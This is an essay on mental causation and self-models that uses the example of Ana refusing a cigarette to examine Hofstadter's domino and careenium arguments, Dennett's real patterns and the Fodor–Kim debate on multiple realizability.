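# Emergence, Levels of Description and the Causal Power of Self-Models

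## Levels of description, realization and self-models

Mental causation is the influence of mental states, such as beliefs, desires and pains, on one another and on what a body does. People take it for granted whenever they explain an action by a thought. Philosophers find it puzzling because a person is also a physical system, and physical laws seem to account for the behaviour of its particles without reference to thoughts. Self-models, the states by which a system represents itself, raise a special case of this puzzle. A woman's picture of who she is seems to guide what she does, but the activity of her neurons already seems sufficient to cause the same behaviour.

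Consider Ana, who gave up smoking a year ago and now thinks of herself as a non-smoker. When a colleague offers her a cigarette, she shakes her head and says, "No thanks, I don't smoke."

If a tremor had shaken Ana's head, the same muscles might have moved in much the same way, but she would not have refused anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, an action differs from a mere movement in having a mental state, such as an intention, among its direct causes. Judgements of responsibility depend on that difference, so it matters whether Ana's thought about herself helped to move her head.

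### Four descriptions of one refusal

A physicist could in principle describe the scene as the movement of particles. Light scatters off the packet into Ana's eyes, ions cross cell membranes, molecules in her neck muscles slide past one another, and air vibrates. This description does not contain the words "cigarette" and "refusal". A neuroscientist would leave out most of this detail and trace the firing of cells from the retina and visual cortex, through many other parts of the brain, to the motor neurons that run to the neck and tongue.

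We can also describe the event in terms of symbols, which are large-scale patterns of brain activity that stand for things. Seeing the packet activates Ana's pattern for cigarettes. That pattern activates others, including her pattern for herself, which is strongly linked to not smoking, and the pattern for declining an offer then becomes active. Her colleague, who knows nothing about any of this, would say that Ana turned the cigarette down because she thinks of herself as a non-smoker. The division into particles, neurons, symbols and minds comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* (Nenu, 2022) sets out and criticises his views.

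Each of the four is a level of description, meaning a vocabulary for describing a system, with its own entities and regularities. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) offers several exact definitions. On one of them, a level is a way of sorting possibilities into classes, and higher levels are coarser sortings. In our example, each possibility is a way the scene outside the office could have gone, specified down to the last particle. Someone using the language of particle physics can distinguish two possibilities that differ only in the position of one sodium ion. Someone who speaks of beliefs and refusals puts those two in the same class, but can distinguish them from a possibility in which Ana takes the cigarette.

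This is why all four descriptions can be true at once. "Ana refused" picks out a class of possibilities, and the complete list of particle positions picks out one member of that class. "Ana refused" and "Ana accepted" cannot both be true, because no possibility belongs to both classes.

List points out that levels form only a partial order, so the ladder with four rungs is a simplification. Biology and geology, for example, may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. He also argues that levels belong to facts and not to things. A slab of marble is not at a higher level than the smaller pieces of marble in it. Ana has a weight as well as beliefs, so she is not at any one level, but the fact that she believes something is at the level of the person.

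### How the levels fit together

Most philosophers hold that Ana's belief about herself supervenes on the physical facts, meaning that the belief could not differ unless something physical also differed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forgery of an El Greco, which matches the original in every microphysical detail. The forgery must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical details of the canvas. Its price could differ and its painter certainly does, so neither of these supervenes on those details.

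List writes supervenience as a function, *s* : W → W′, where W is the set of ways the world could be at the lower level and W′ is the set of ways it could be at the higher level. Because *s* is a function, a full specification of the particles determines what Ana believes. Every higher-level possibility has at least one lower-level possibility that maps to it. These functions can be chained, so if symbols supervene on neurons and neurons on particles, symbols supervene on particles.

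How much of the world has to go into W depends on the fact in question. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on it depend only on the ink, but whether it is genuine depends on who printed it and where. Some facts about Ana also depend on more than her present physical makeup. A molecule-for-molecule copy of her, assembled this morning, would shake its head just as she does, but it would never have given up smoking. What her thoughts are about may also depend on her surroundings, as content externalists argue.

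Supervenience is a weaker relation than it looks. As Bennett notes, the area of a circle supervenes on its radius and the radius supervenes equally on the area, though they cannot each be the basis of the other. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 even supervenes, trivially, on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because it cannot vary at all and so cannot vary while the colour stays the same. So even if Ana's belief supervenes on her neurons, it does not follow that the neurons explain the belief, let alone cause it.

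Realization is a closer relation, between a higher-level state and the particular lower-level state that constitutes it on an occasion. When Ana thinks of herself as a non-smoker outside the office, her thought consists at that moment in a certain pattern of neural firing. The firing does not precede the thought and cause it, as a match produces a flame.

Multiple realizability is the fact that one higher-level state can be realized by many different lower-level states. *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) explains the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not by what they are made of, by comparing them to watches, which may run on a spring or a quartz crystal. Memory is the leading example in Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024). Humans remember using the hippocampus, while bees use quite different structures called mushroom bodies. In 1967 the philosopher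 Hilary Putnam used such comparisons to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is one type of brain state, as water is H₂O. He argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, and that their brains are unlikely to all be in the same kind of state at those times.

How often this happens in nature is disputed. In one well-known experiment, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex and the animals could still see, which seemed to show vision realized in a different kind of tissue. According to Polger, critics reply that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. On that reading, the experiment is not a clear case of the same capacity realized in different tissue.

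Ana's case does not depend on the ferrets. Putnam's conclusion requires realizers that differ in kind, but arguments about causation can often rely on a much weaker claim. Here, the claim is that Ana would still have had the belief, and still have refused, if a few ions or neurons had behaved differently, and this is hard to deny.

The last of the general notions is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Ana's head can be traced back through muscle fibres and motor neurons to the visual cortex, the retina and the light from the packet. If closure holds, this chain of physical causes has no gap for something non-physical to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the main argument for closure, which is that physicists have found the causes of a great many physical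 events and have never needed to add an irreducibly mental one. But the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that we should reject closure if it threatens ordinary explanations by beliefs and desires, and Robin Hendry has found signs in chemistry that wholes influence their parts in ways the principle forbids.

Ana's belief could have effects even if closure is true. An event with a sufficient physical cause might also have another cause, and the belief might itself be physical. Ruling the belief out as a cause requires a further premise, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known attempt to supply one.

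### Symbols and self-models

In logic and computing, a symbol is a written token, such as the letter *x* or a plus sign. It has a definite shape and is either present or absent. It does nothing until a person or a machine applies a rule to it, and the rule depends only on its shape. Somebody has to stipulate what the symbol stands for.

Symbols in Hofstadter's sense are instead brain structures that correspond to concepts. Nenu describes them as groups of neurons that fire together when someone perceives an instance of the concept or merely thinks of one. They overlap and have no clear edges. They can be faintly or strongly active, and one active symbol can activate others without anyone applying a rule. Ana's symbol for cigarettes is connected to cigarettes through her long acquaintance with them, without anyone having to stipulate the connection. On this view, a train of thought is a succession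 of active symbols.

Hofstadter does not commit to a view of what a symbol looks like physically, and Nenu objects that he assumes there is a symbol for the self instead of arguing for it. Hofstadter models the self on the logician Kurt Gödel's self-referring sentence. Gödel gave full instructions for constructing that sentence, but Hofstadter does not explain how to construct a self out of neurons. The symbolic description of Ana's refusal is therefore more of a hypothesis than the descriptions on either side of it, since few people doubt that she has neurons and beliefs.

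A self-model is a state inside a system that represents that system's own body, abilities, traits or mental states. Ana's includes the position of her hands, roughly how far she can run, her moods, and the belief, true or not, that she does not smoke. Hofstadter expects evolution to produce something like a self-model, because natural selection favours creatures that can sort what is around them into food, predators and mates, and the creature itself is the one thing that is always present. But the self-model is only a part of Ana, and it leaves out nearly everything about her, including almost all of what her neurons are doing.

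### Four questions about Ana's refusal

Anyone who explains Ana's refusal by her view of herself is committed to four claims: that higher-level patterns such as beliefs are real, that they are causes, that what a state represents affects what it causes, and that a self-model in particular guides behaviour. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be false even if all the earlier ones are true.

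Sorting possibilities into classes is easy. One could group all the brain states that occur on Tuesdays and name the class, but no one would think this had revealed anything about the world. If Ana's belief is more than a convenient label for many neural states, something must distinguish it from the Tuesday class.

A real pattern might still have no effects. Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing, so Ana's belief would accompany her refusal without causing it. The fact that beliefs provide good explanations does not refute this view. Robertson and Wilson, introducing the collection *Levels of Explanation*, observe that philosophers of explanation have gradually come to agree that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. An epiphenomenalist can accept this and add that a helpful explanation may mention something that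 accompanies the cause rather than the cause itself.

Another problem concerns what the state represents. A shopping list folded under a table leg stops the table from wobbling, whatever is written on it. If Ana's belief moves her muscles purely through its electrical and chemical properties, the fact that it is about smoking may be as irrelevant to her movements as the words on the list are to the table. Philosophers ask whether a mental state is ever a cause *qua* mental, that is, because of its mental features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate problem that remains even for people who reject immaterial souls.

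Finally, beliefs about oneself may have no effect on behavior even if other beliefs do. Perhaps Ana refused because the smell turned her stomach or her boss was watching, and she thought of herself as a non-smoker only when she heard her own words. To find out, one would have to change only her self-model and see whether she still refused. That is difficult to do with a person, but the question is at least of a kind that an experiment could settle, which is not obviously true of whether patterns are real.

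### Inaccurate self-models and the question of consciousness

A self-model can steer behaviour without being accurate. Suppose Ana refuses a cigarette because she believes she is a non-smoker, although she smoked three at a wedding last month. Her belief is arguably false, but it can still affect what she does, just as a driver with a faulty map will turn where the map shows a road. Acting on the belief may even make it more accurate, since each cigarette she refuses brings her a little closer to being a non-smoker. An accurate part of a self-model can also have no effect on a particular action. Ana may know that she is left-handed, but that knowledge had nothing to do with her refusal. We therefore need separate evidence for whether a self-model is accurate and whether it influences behaviour.

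Hofstadter thinks a self-model's inaccuracy goes much deeper than a few forgotten cigarettes. He calls the "I" the most central and complex symbol in the brain, but he also calls selves "self-perceiving, self-inventing, locked-in mirages", a line quoted in Closer To Truth's *Hofstadter's Strange Loops*. The two descriptions are compatible because an illusion can still affect what people do, as when thirsty people walk towards a mirage that contains no water.

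Discovering that a system's self-model steers it would not show that the system is conscious. A phone that estimates its own battery charge and dims its screen when the estimate falls has a very small self-model that governs some of its behavior, but few people would conclude that the phone feels anything. Philosophers make the same point with zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to conscious people but with no experience at all. Ana's zombie twin would have the same patterns of firing and would shake its head through the same physical causes. David Chalmers holds that such a creature is possible in principle, though the actual laws of nature rule it out; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as still in lively dispute. If Chalmers is right, no discovery about the causes of Ana's refusal could by itself establish that any experience went with it. Even if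 he is wrong, it takes a further argument to show that a system with an effective self-model is conscious. Hofstadter has one, which treats awareness as the brain's monitoring of its own activity by way of the self-symbol. But that is a theory of consciousness, and a reader can reject it and still agree with everything he holds about causes.

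## Hofstadter's dominoes and marbles: the case for higher-level causes

Hofstadter's argument that ideas are causes relies on two imaginary machines, one built of dominoes and the other of magnetic marbles. His dialogue *Who Shoves Whom Around Inside the Careenium?* (1982) is named after the marble machine. Both machines appear in his *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), which makes the argument at length in its second and third chapters.

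Hofstadter once came across a book called *Molecular Gods: How Molecules Determine Our Behavior*, thought about the title, and put the book back on the shelf. He asked whether molecules in his brain had moved his arm or whether his ideas about the title had. His phrasing of the question comes from the neurologist Roger Sperry, who wanted to know who pushes whom around inside the skull. Hofstadter, a physicist's son, was sure that the four basic forces of physics cause every event, but he was equally sure that religious dogma has caused wars and that professional jealousy has caused nasty book reviews. He wanted to keep both convictions.

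### Thermodynamics as a model for psychology

Thermodynamics describes a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume. Statistical mechanics derives the same behaviour from the motions of enormous numbers of molecules. Physicists say that statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. Hofstadter agrees, and adds that the explanation also justifies ignoring the individual molecules when studying the gas, because their averages are so dependable.

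His example is a car engine. The spark plug fires, the gas in the cylinder heats up, its pressure rises, and the piston moves outwards. An engineer can design the engine without working out the path of a single molecule. The standard formula for the pressure of an ideal gas, *p* = ⅓*nm*⟨*v*²⟩, shows why. Here *n* is the number of molecules per unit of volume, *m* is the mass of each, and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of their squared speeds. The individual speeds affect the pressure only through this average, so two gases can push a piston equally hard even if their molecules move differently.

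Hofstadter wants psychology to relate to neuroscience as thermodynamics relates to statistical mechanics. He coins "thinkodynamics" for the study of large-scale patterns in the brain, such as those involved in choosing, making mistakes and being reminded of things. He uses "statistical mentalics" for the collective behaviour of the small parts, such as neurotransmitters crossing synapses. Ana's colleague, who explains Ana's refusal by Ana's view of herself, is doing thinkodynamics.

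The analogy between gases and brains is incomplete because nobody has a formula for deriving beliefs from neurons, as physicists have for deriving pressure from molecules. Hofstadter concedes part of this difference, noting that a gas has one natural step up, from the molecules to the whole, while a brain has many levels in between. This makes it hard even to imagine a neural explanation of why he reshelved a book. Thermodynamics is a clear case of a higher level that people can study on its own, but that doesn't mean psychology is another.

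### The domino computer

Each domino in the first machine has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so a chain of dominoes can carry one signal after another. Chains can split, join and run in loops. With the right timing, a network of them can carry out a computation, and Hofstadter imagines one that tests whether a number is prime.

To enter the number 641, someone lines up exactly 641 dominoes in a stretch reserved for the input and then tips the machine's first domino. The input stretch falls and sets off a series of loops. One tests whether 641 is divisible by 2, another whether it is divisible by 3, and so on. If a loop finds a divisor, a signal runs down what Hofstadter calls the divisor stretch. If the machine runs out of candidates, a different stretch falls, which signals a prime. In this case the divisor stretch stays up. (Testing the primes up to 23 is enough,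 since the next prime is 29 and 29² is already more than 641.)

An observer who does not know what the machine is for points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. Someone might answer that its neighbour never fell, which is true but raises the same question about the neighbour. *Beyond World Models* (2025), which uses the example to ask what an AI system would need to understand what it tracks, follows this kind of answer back as far as it will go, to the statement that none of the patterns of motion started by the first domino ever includes this one. The observer could hear all of this and still not know why the domino never falls.

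The other answer is that 641 is prime. It does not mention dominoes, springs or gravity, but it lets the observer predict much more. She can tell that the domino will stay up for 643 and 647 and fall for 642, and that a machine made of gears would give the same results if it ran the same test. Hofstadter calls primality the best explanation and perhaps the only one, but "only" goes too far, since he accepts that the answer about the neighbour is correct.

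Primality is also only part of the explanation. If someone had glued down a domino near the start of the divisor stretch, the dominoes beyond it would stay up for 642 too. "641 is prime" explains what the observer sees only because the builder laid out the network so that a signal reaches that stretch if and only if the number has a divisor. Hofstadter allows for this, since in his view the overall arrangement of the dominoes determines what happens, and someone who understands the arrangement can use primality as a shortcut to the result.

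Hofstadter draws the same lesson from a traffic jam. A driver who honks at the car in front is treating it as the cause of the delay, which would be reasonable in thick fog. A driver who can see stationary cars in every lane realizes that the cause lies elsewhere, such as the morning rush hour or a blizzard ten miles ahead. But this example mixes two kinds of remote cause. The blizzard is further away than the next car, but it is an ordinary physical event that can clearly stop traffic. The rush hour is a better parallel to primality, because it is a pattern in what thousands of drivers are doing.

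Hofstadter moves from machines to minds by imagining someone monitoring a neuron in his brain that never fires while a certain piece of music is playing. One could explain this by saying that the cells feeding into it never fire together, or that he does not care for the style of Fats Domino. He warns against concluding that this neuron has the job of registering his taste, since it is only one of many that take part, like a single voter in a national election.

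### The careenium

Someone designed the domino computer and decided what its parts would mean. With the careenium, Hofstadter tries to picture something more like a brain. Such a system could have evolved, and large patterns in it come to stand for events outside it.

Hofstadter imagines a frictionless pool table crowded with tiny magnetic marbles called simms, which never stop moving. Simms that collide slowly can stick together, forming clusters of thousands or millions. He calls these clusters simmballs, a pun on "symbols". A simmball keeps losing simms from its edge and picking up others, so it does not depend on any particular set of marbles.

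The walls of the table connect the simmballs to the outside world. A wall flexes inwards a little when a breeze or a knock strikes it, so the simms rebound from it differently and slightly shift the simmballs nearby. Hofstadter supposes that one simmball always responds to breezes in a standard way and another to sharp blows, so that someone who knew the code could read the history of outside events from the positions of the simmballs.

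To a viewer standing close, the simms dash about and the simmballs seem fixed, like the pins of a pinball machine. Hofstadter then speeds up the film, so that the slow drift of the simmballs becomes visible and the simms move too fast to see. He also moves the camera back until the simms are too small to make out. The viewer now sees only large objects on a grey background, which approach one another, set one another off and join into larger patterns. Nothing on the table has changed, and simmballs still influence one another through vast numbers of collisions between simms, but the viewer can follow the action without seeing those collisions.

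Hofstadter says that what pushes what depends on the level one chooses to look at. Close up, the simms push the simmballs about, while from a distance the simmballs push one another. He says the higher-level answer is consistent with the laws of physics.

Hofstadter imagines a physicist who dismisses the simmballs as epiphenomena. The physicist means only that they consist of smaller things and that an explanation could in principle leave them out, not that they have no effects. A volcano is also an epiphenomenon in this sense, even though it can bury a town.

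Hofstadter replies that nobody could understand anything in the physicist's terms. Particles interact across the boundaries that people draw around objects, so a particle-level explanation of any event would spread without limit. In 1993 he read newspaper reports that a comet was going to hit Jupiter the following year. Some readers must have lingered over the story and left a moment later than they otherwise would have, and some of them must have had minor car accidents as a result. A particle-level account of one such accident would have to include a comet hundreds of millions of miles away. This is a good argument that people need higher-level descriptions, but the physicist can accept it and attribute that need to human limits.

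Another weakness is that Hofstadter stipulates the careenium's most important feature, that simmballs trigger one another according to a "logic" that has to do with what they stand for. He describes no mechanism that would produce this logic. He compares the simmballs to specks suspended in water, which jiggle because molecules too small to see keep striking them. The specks are also the only visible actors, but their motion is random. The careenium helps us picture a higher level with its own order, but only research on brains could establish that brains have one.

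### A record started a millisecond later

When Hofstadter was eight, he heard a Chopin étude on his parents' record player and fell in love with it. If his mother had lowered the needle a millisecond later, every air molecule in the room would have taken a different path, but he would have heard the same music. He concludes that the lower level is entirely responsible for what happens but irrelevant to it.

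The two halves of that statement are compatible. The air matters because without it the boy would have heard nothing, but it does not matter which of countless possible arrangements of molecules carried the sound.

With coin tosses, we can calculate how little the details matter. Hofstadter observes that a million tosses will reliably give within one per cent of 500,000 heads, whether one uses pennies or quarters, on Earth or on Mars. The standard deviation of the number of heads is √(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500. One per cent of 500,000 is 5,000, or ten standard deviations, and the chance of missing by more than that is less than one in 10²². But this assumes a fair toss. A coin weighted to land heads 52 per cent of the time will give about 520,000, and its weighting is a lower-level fact. So only some lower-level details are irrelevant, and we have to investigate to find out which.

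Hofstadter sometimes forgets this. He claims that his life would have gone exactly as it did even if the needle had come down a whole second later. A few pages later, discussing the comet, he imagines a reader reaching a traffic light one second late, and lists car accidents and the conception of babies among the effects of such small disturbances. The later passage is more believable. He also grants that the position of a player's little finger can decide a basketball championship, and that we cannot predict our own slips of the tongue.

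The remaining claim is about particular outcomes, namely that the same music would have reached the boy's ear. The corresponding claim about Ana, that she would have refused even if a few neurons had behaved differently, holds only if her mind was made up, because if she was wavering, a few cells might have changed her decision.

### The argument in steps

Hofstadter does not set out his reasoning as a list of premises, but it can be reconstructed like this:

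1. The laws of physics and the arrangement of a system's parts account for everything that happens in it, without any extra force.
2. The best explanation of some of what happens refers to a higher-level pattern, such as the primality of the input or the pressure of a gas.
3. These outcomes would have been the same if the lower-level details had differed in any of a great many ways.
4. If the best explanation of an outcome depends on a pattern, then that pattern plays a causal role in the outcome.
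5. So some higher-level patterns play a causal role.
6. A brain is a system of this kind, and ideas are among its higher-level patterns.
7. So ideas play a causal role.

Hofstadter clearly accepts premise 1. He holds that the local laws of physics determine what every domino does, and that "macroscopic forces" such as jealousy are ways of describing complicated patterns that the basic forces produce. He is not suggesting that primality exerts a physical force that holds a domino upright.

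Few people would dispute premise 2, but "best" covers two merits, and Hofstadter praises the answer about primality for both its efficiency and its insight. Efficiency depends on who is explaining, since a being that could track every domino would not need a shortcut. Insight is harder to attribute to human limits. Such a being could predict every run of the machine correctly without noticing that the inputs that leave the divisor stretch standing are all prime, and they are prime whether or not anyone notices.

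Premise 3 helps explain why premise 2 is true, since an explanation can safely omit details that make no difference to the outcome. But premise 3 alone does not establish what the causes are. Someone who thinks one particular swarm of molecules moved the boy's eardrum can agree that a different swarm would have moved it in the same way.

So the step from explanations to causes rests on premise 4 alone. Hofstadter says the primality of 641 can really play a causal role in a physical system, and his only reason is that "the most efficient and most insight-affording explanation" depends on the number being prime.

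### From explanation to cause

Premise 4 is false as it stands, and prime numbers provide a counterexample. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) discusses the number 173, which is the sum of two squares, 13² + 2². The explanation is that 173 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and by a theorem of Fermat's, every such prime is the sum of two squares. The same explanation applies to 641, which is 25² + 4². The primality of 641 is essential to the explanation, but it did not cause 641 to be a sum of two squares.

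Even if Hofstadter restricted the premise to explanations of physical events, such as a domino's staying up, primality would be an awkward candidate for a cause. *Mathematical Explanations* starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causal explanation, which uses models of how some variables depend on others. Mathematical truths hold in every such model, so the standard version of the definition excludes them from explanations. The paper treats this as a defect and offers a new definition for mathematics. The difficulty for the domino computer remains. The number 641 could not have failed to be prime, so there is no possible run of the machine in which it has a divisor other than 1 and itself.

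It would help to replace the fact about the number 641 with a fact about the machine, that its input stretch contains a prime number of dominoes. This could easily have been otherwise, since one more domino would have made the total 642, which is not prime. It also fits Hofstadter's comparison with temperature, which is a state of a gas at a particular time. We could use a difference-making account of causation to test whether this property is a cause of the domino's staying up, but Hofstadter does not attempt this.

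Readers disagree about what Hofstadter was claiming in the book. Maden (2025), in *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*, takes him to hold that abstractions have real causal power and that mental properties govern physical ones. Nenu considers him ultimately a reductionist, for whom physical causation comes first and patterns interact only in a "sort of" causal way. The reviewer in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* finds the argument about 641 inescapable, and thinks it arbitrary to regard microphysical explanations as more fundamental. But the reviewer complains that Hofstadter later disowns the argument when he writes that consciousness cannot push matter around because physical law alone would determine what matter does. The reviewer objects that laws do not push anything, since they are only predictions and explanations. That is fair, but "641 is prime" does not push anything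 either, so comparing explanations cannot settle what causes what.

Hofstadter's text gives some support to each of them. In his third chapter, the primality of 641 plays a causal role. In the fourth, Hofstadter describes talk of desires making things move as "nothing but a more efficient rewording" of talk about forces. If it is only a rewording, there is one set of causes under two descriptions, and Ana's belief moves her head only in the sense that her neurons do. If the higher-level pattern is a cause in addition to the neurons, he needs to explain how both can cause the same movement.

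Hofstadter would need to say what causing is, but he does not choose between two theories that give different answers. On the first theory, to cause something is to pass energy or momentum to it. The simmballs get all their energy from the simms, as Hofstadter remarks, so simms do all the pushing on the table, and primality has no energy to pass on. On the second, a cause is something the effect depends on. One simmball may then move another, because if the first had been elsewhere, the second would have stayed where it was, whatever the individual simms were doing. People who held different theories could agree about every collision in the careenium and still disagree about what moved what.

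## Real patterns, weak and strong emergence, and downward causation

A belief has to exist before it can cause anything, and Hofstadter's machines do not show how Ana's belief differs from an arbitrary category, such as the brain states that occur on Tuesdays. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for this difference in *Real Patterns* (1991).

### Dennett's test for a real pattern

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists and engineers could hardly do without the concept. He contrasts it with a point he made up, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but it isn't worth learning about.

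Dennett explains the difference using data compression. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, each dot black or white. You can send any such picture by listing its dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits. But if every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black, you can describe the picture in a short sentence. If a few dots are wrong, you can add a list of exceptions and still use far fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He borrows the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no shorter description.

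A pattern can survive a lot of noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, there are C(900, 225) possible sets of wrong dots, so specifying which dots are wrong takes about log₂ C(900, 225) ≈ 725 bits. Describing the stripes takes only a few more bits, so the total is still well under the 900 needed to list every dot. If half the dots are wrong, specifying them takes about 895 bits, and describing the stripes uses up the few bits that remain. The picture is then indistinguishable from random dots, and Dennett thinks it makes no sense to insist that the stripes are still there.

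A short label is not enough to pass the test. One could call six such pictures A to F and send a single letter for each, but Dennett points out that a system able to name every possible picture would need 2⁹⁰⁰ names, most of them as long as the dot-by-dot list. The Tuesday category fails for a similar reason, since someone who knows that a brain state occurred on a Tuesday still has to describe the state from scratch. But knowing that Ana thinks of herself as a non-smoker makes it possible to describe her behaviour at parties, in airports and after dinner in a few words, adding only the exceptions.

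### A glider in the Game of Life

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and time advances in ticks. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next tick. These rules alone determine how the grid changes, so they serve as its physics.

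Here are five successive states of a small configuration called a glider, with # for a living cell:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At tick 0 the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one living neighbour, so they die. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours each, so they come alive. After four ticks the original shape has returned, one cell lower and one cell further right. Since the same rules apply everywhere, it will repeat this movement as long as nothing gets in its way.

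Suppose a glider is alone on a grid of 200 by 200 cells and we want to know where it will be in 400 ticks. At the level of cells, we have to apply the rules to 40,000 cells 400 times, which makes 16 million small calculations. At the level of gliders, we divide 400 by 4 and move the glider 100 cells down and 100 to the right. This second description also includes something absent from the rules, an object that moves. The cells themselves stay in place and only switch on and off.

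This shortcut can lead to errors because the glider rule, unlike the cell rules, has exceptions. It holds only "provided nothing encroaches", and a stray living cell in the wrong place can destroy a glider. Configurations called eaters destroy gliders regularly and then repair themselves.

The higher-level description saves more work as the configuration grows. Gliders and eaters can serve as parts of a general-purpose computer. One design for a self-reproducing computer of this kind would cover about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. If the computer were playing chess, an observer who knew how to read the configuration could predict its next move by looking for a good one. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might wreck the machine, but she would avoid following trillions of cells through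 hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett thinks we accept the same trade-off when we predict one another's behaviour. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at her, a prediction nobody could make by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

Anyone with a pencil can check that gliders behave this way, whereas Hofstadter only stipulated the order among his simmballs.

### Money and jade

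Jerry Fodor had already defended higher-level patterns in *Special Sciences* (1974), arguing that sciences such as economics and psychology need not reduce to physics. If such a science has a law that events of kind *S*₁ bring about events of kind *S*₂, reducing that law requires finding physical kinds *P*₁ and *P*₂ such that it is a law that an event is *S*₁ if and only if it is *P*₁, and a law that it is *S*₂ if and only if it is *P*₂. It must also be a law of physics that *P*₁ events bring about *P*₂ events.

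Fodor doubts that such physical kinds usually exist. His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, which concerns monetary exchanges. People have made these exchanges by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills and by signing cheques. Every exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be what Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Physics has no laws about that list. So economics can have its own laws even though every event in an economy is physical. He expects the same of psychology, because many kinds of nervous system, and perhaps machines, might have the same psychology.

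Kim turned this argument around in 1992, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. He asked why pain should be able to appear in a law if the list of physical states that realize it is too mixed to do so. His example is jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we found that every green sample of jade ever examined was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so "jade is green" would not be well confirmed, despite millions of favourable cases. Observed cases of a genuine law support predictions about new cases, but these samples would not support the prediction that the next piece of jade will be green, since it might be nephrite.

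Kim thinks pain may be like jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If Martians feel pain but have quite different brains, we have no reason to expect the same of them, since the generalization holds for humans only because of how human brains work. Psychology would then split into a human psychology, a reptile psychology and so on, and each could be reduced to the physiology of its own species.

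But anything can be described as a mixture. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet nobody doubts that they are a proper kind. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter, while jadeite and nephrite may not be. This seems right, but it means we have to ask whether the realizers of each higher-level kind behave alike. Dennett suggests that they sometimes would because natural selection favours some regularities, whatever materials are available. No such process made nephrite resemble jadeite, but humans and lizards both descend from animals that survived partly because they recoiled from injury. We can therefore reasonably expect an injured lizard to recoil even if its brain does the job differently. This reasoning gives much less support to predictions about whether the lizard will become anxious.

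McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds as scientific ones. Fodor answered Kim by asking why there is anything except physics, and Loewer (2009) takes up that question in *Why is there anything except physics?*. Fodor and Kim both assume that multiple realizability is widespread. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* rejects this premise, arguing that the evidence for it is much weaker than Fodor supposed.

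Ana is human, so her belief can belong to a respectable science even if Kim is right about Martians. Kim's argument also uses the causal inheritance principle, which matters more for her. It holds that if a physical state realizes a mental property on some occasion, that instance of the mental property has exactly the same causal powers as the physical state. As Ana stands outside the office, her belief therefore has only the causal powers of the neural firing that realizes it, and it has all of them. Kim says that denying this means accepting powers that "magically emerge" at the higher level.

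### Why predicting is not causing

Dennett's test can establish that Ana's belief is a real pattern, but not that the belief causes her refusal, because many patterns are useful for predicting things they do not cause. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle would not cause one.

*The Material Mind* gives the example of a radio station that broadcasts in all directions, with two receivers at equal distances on opposite sides of it. Whenever a signal reaches one receiver, it reaches the other at the same moment, and if no signal had reached the first, none would have reached the second. This is a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, since a log of one receiver's signals makes a log of the other's unnecessary. The two arrivals have a common cause at the station, but neither causes the other, because not even light could get from one receiver to the other in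 time.

Dennett addressed this difficulty in a footnote, after some readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. He replied that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has thereby found a causal power. He imagines a restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning will predict the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering will.

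That is a convincing example of a cause because the owner could test it, not because of the prediction. The owner could change the lettering without changing the meaning, or the reverse, and count the customers each time. Dennett mentions such tests, in which someone varies one thing and watches for a change in another. The barometer would fail such a test. His footnote therefore relies on a difference-making account of causation, which his criterion for real patterns does not contain.

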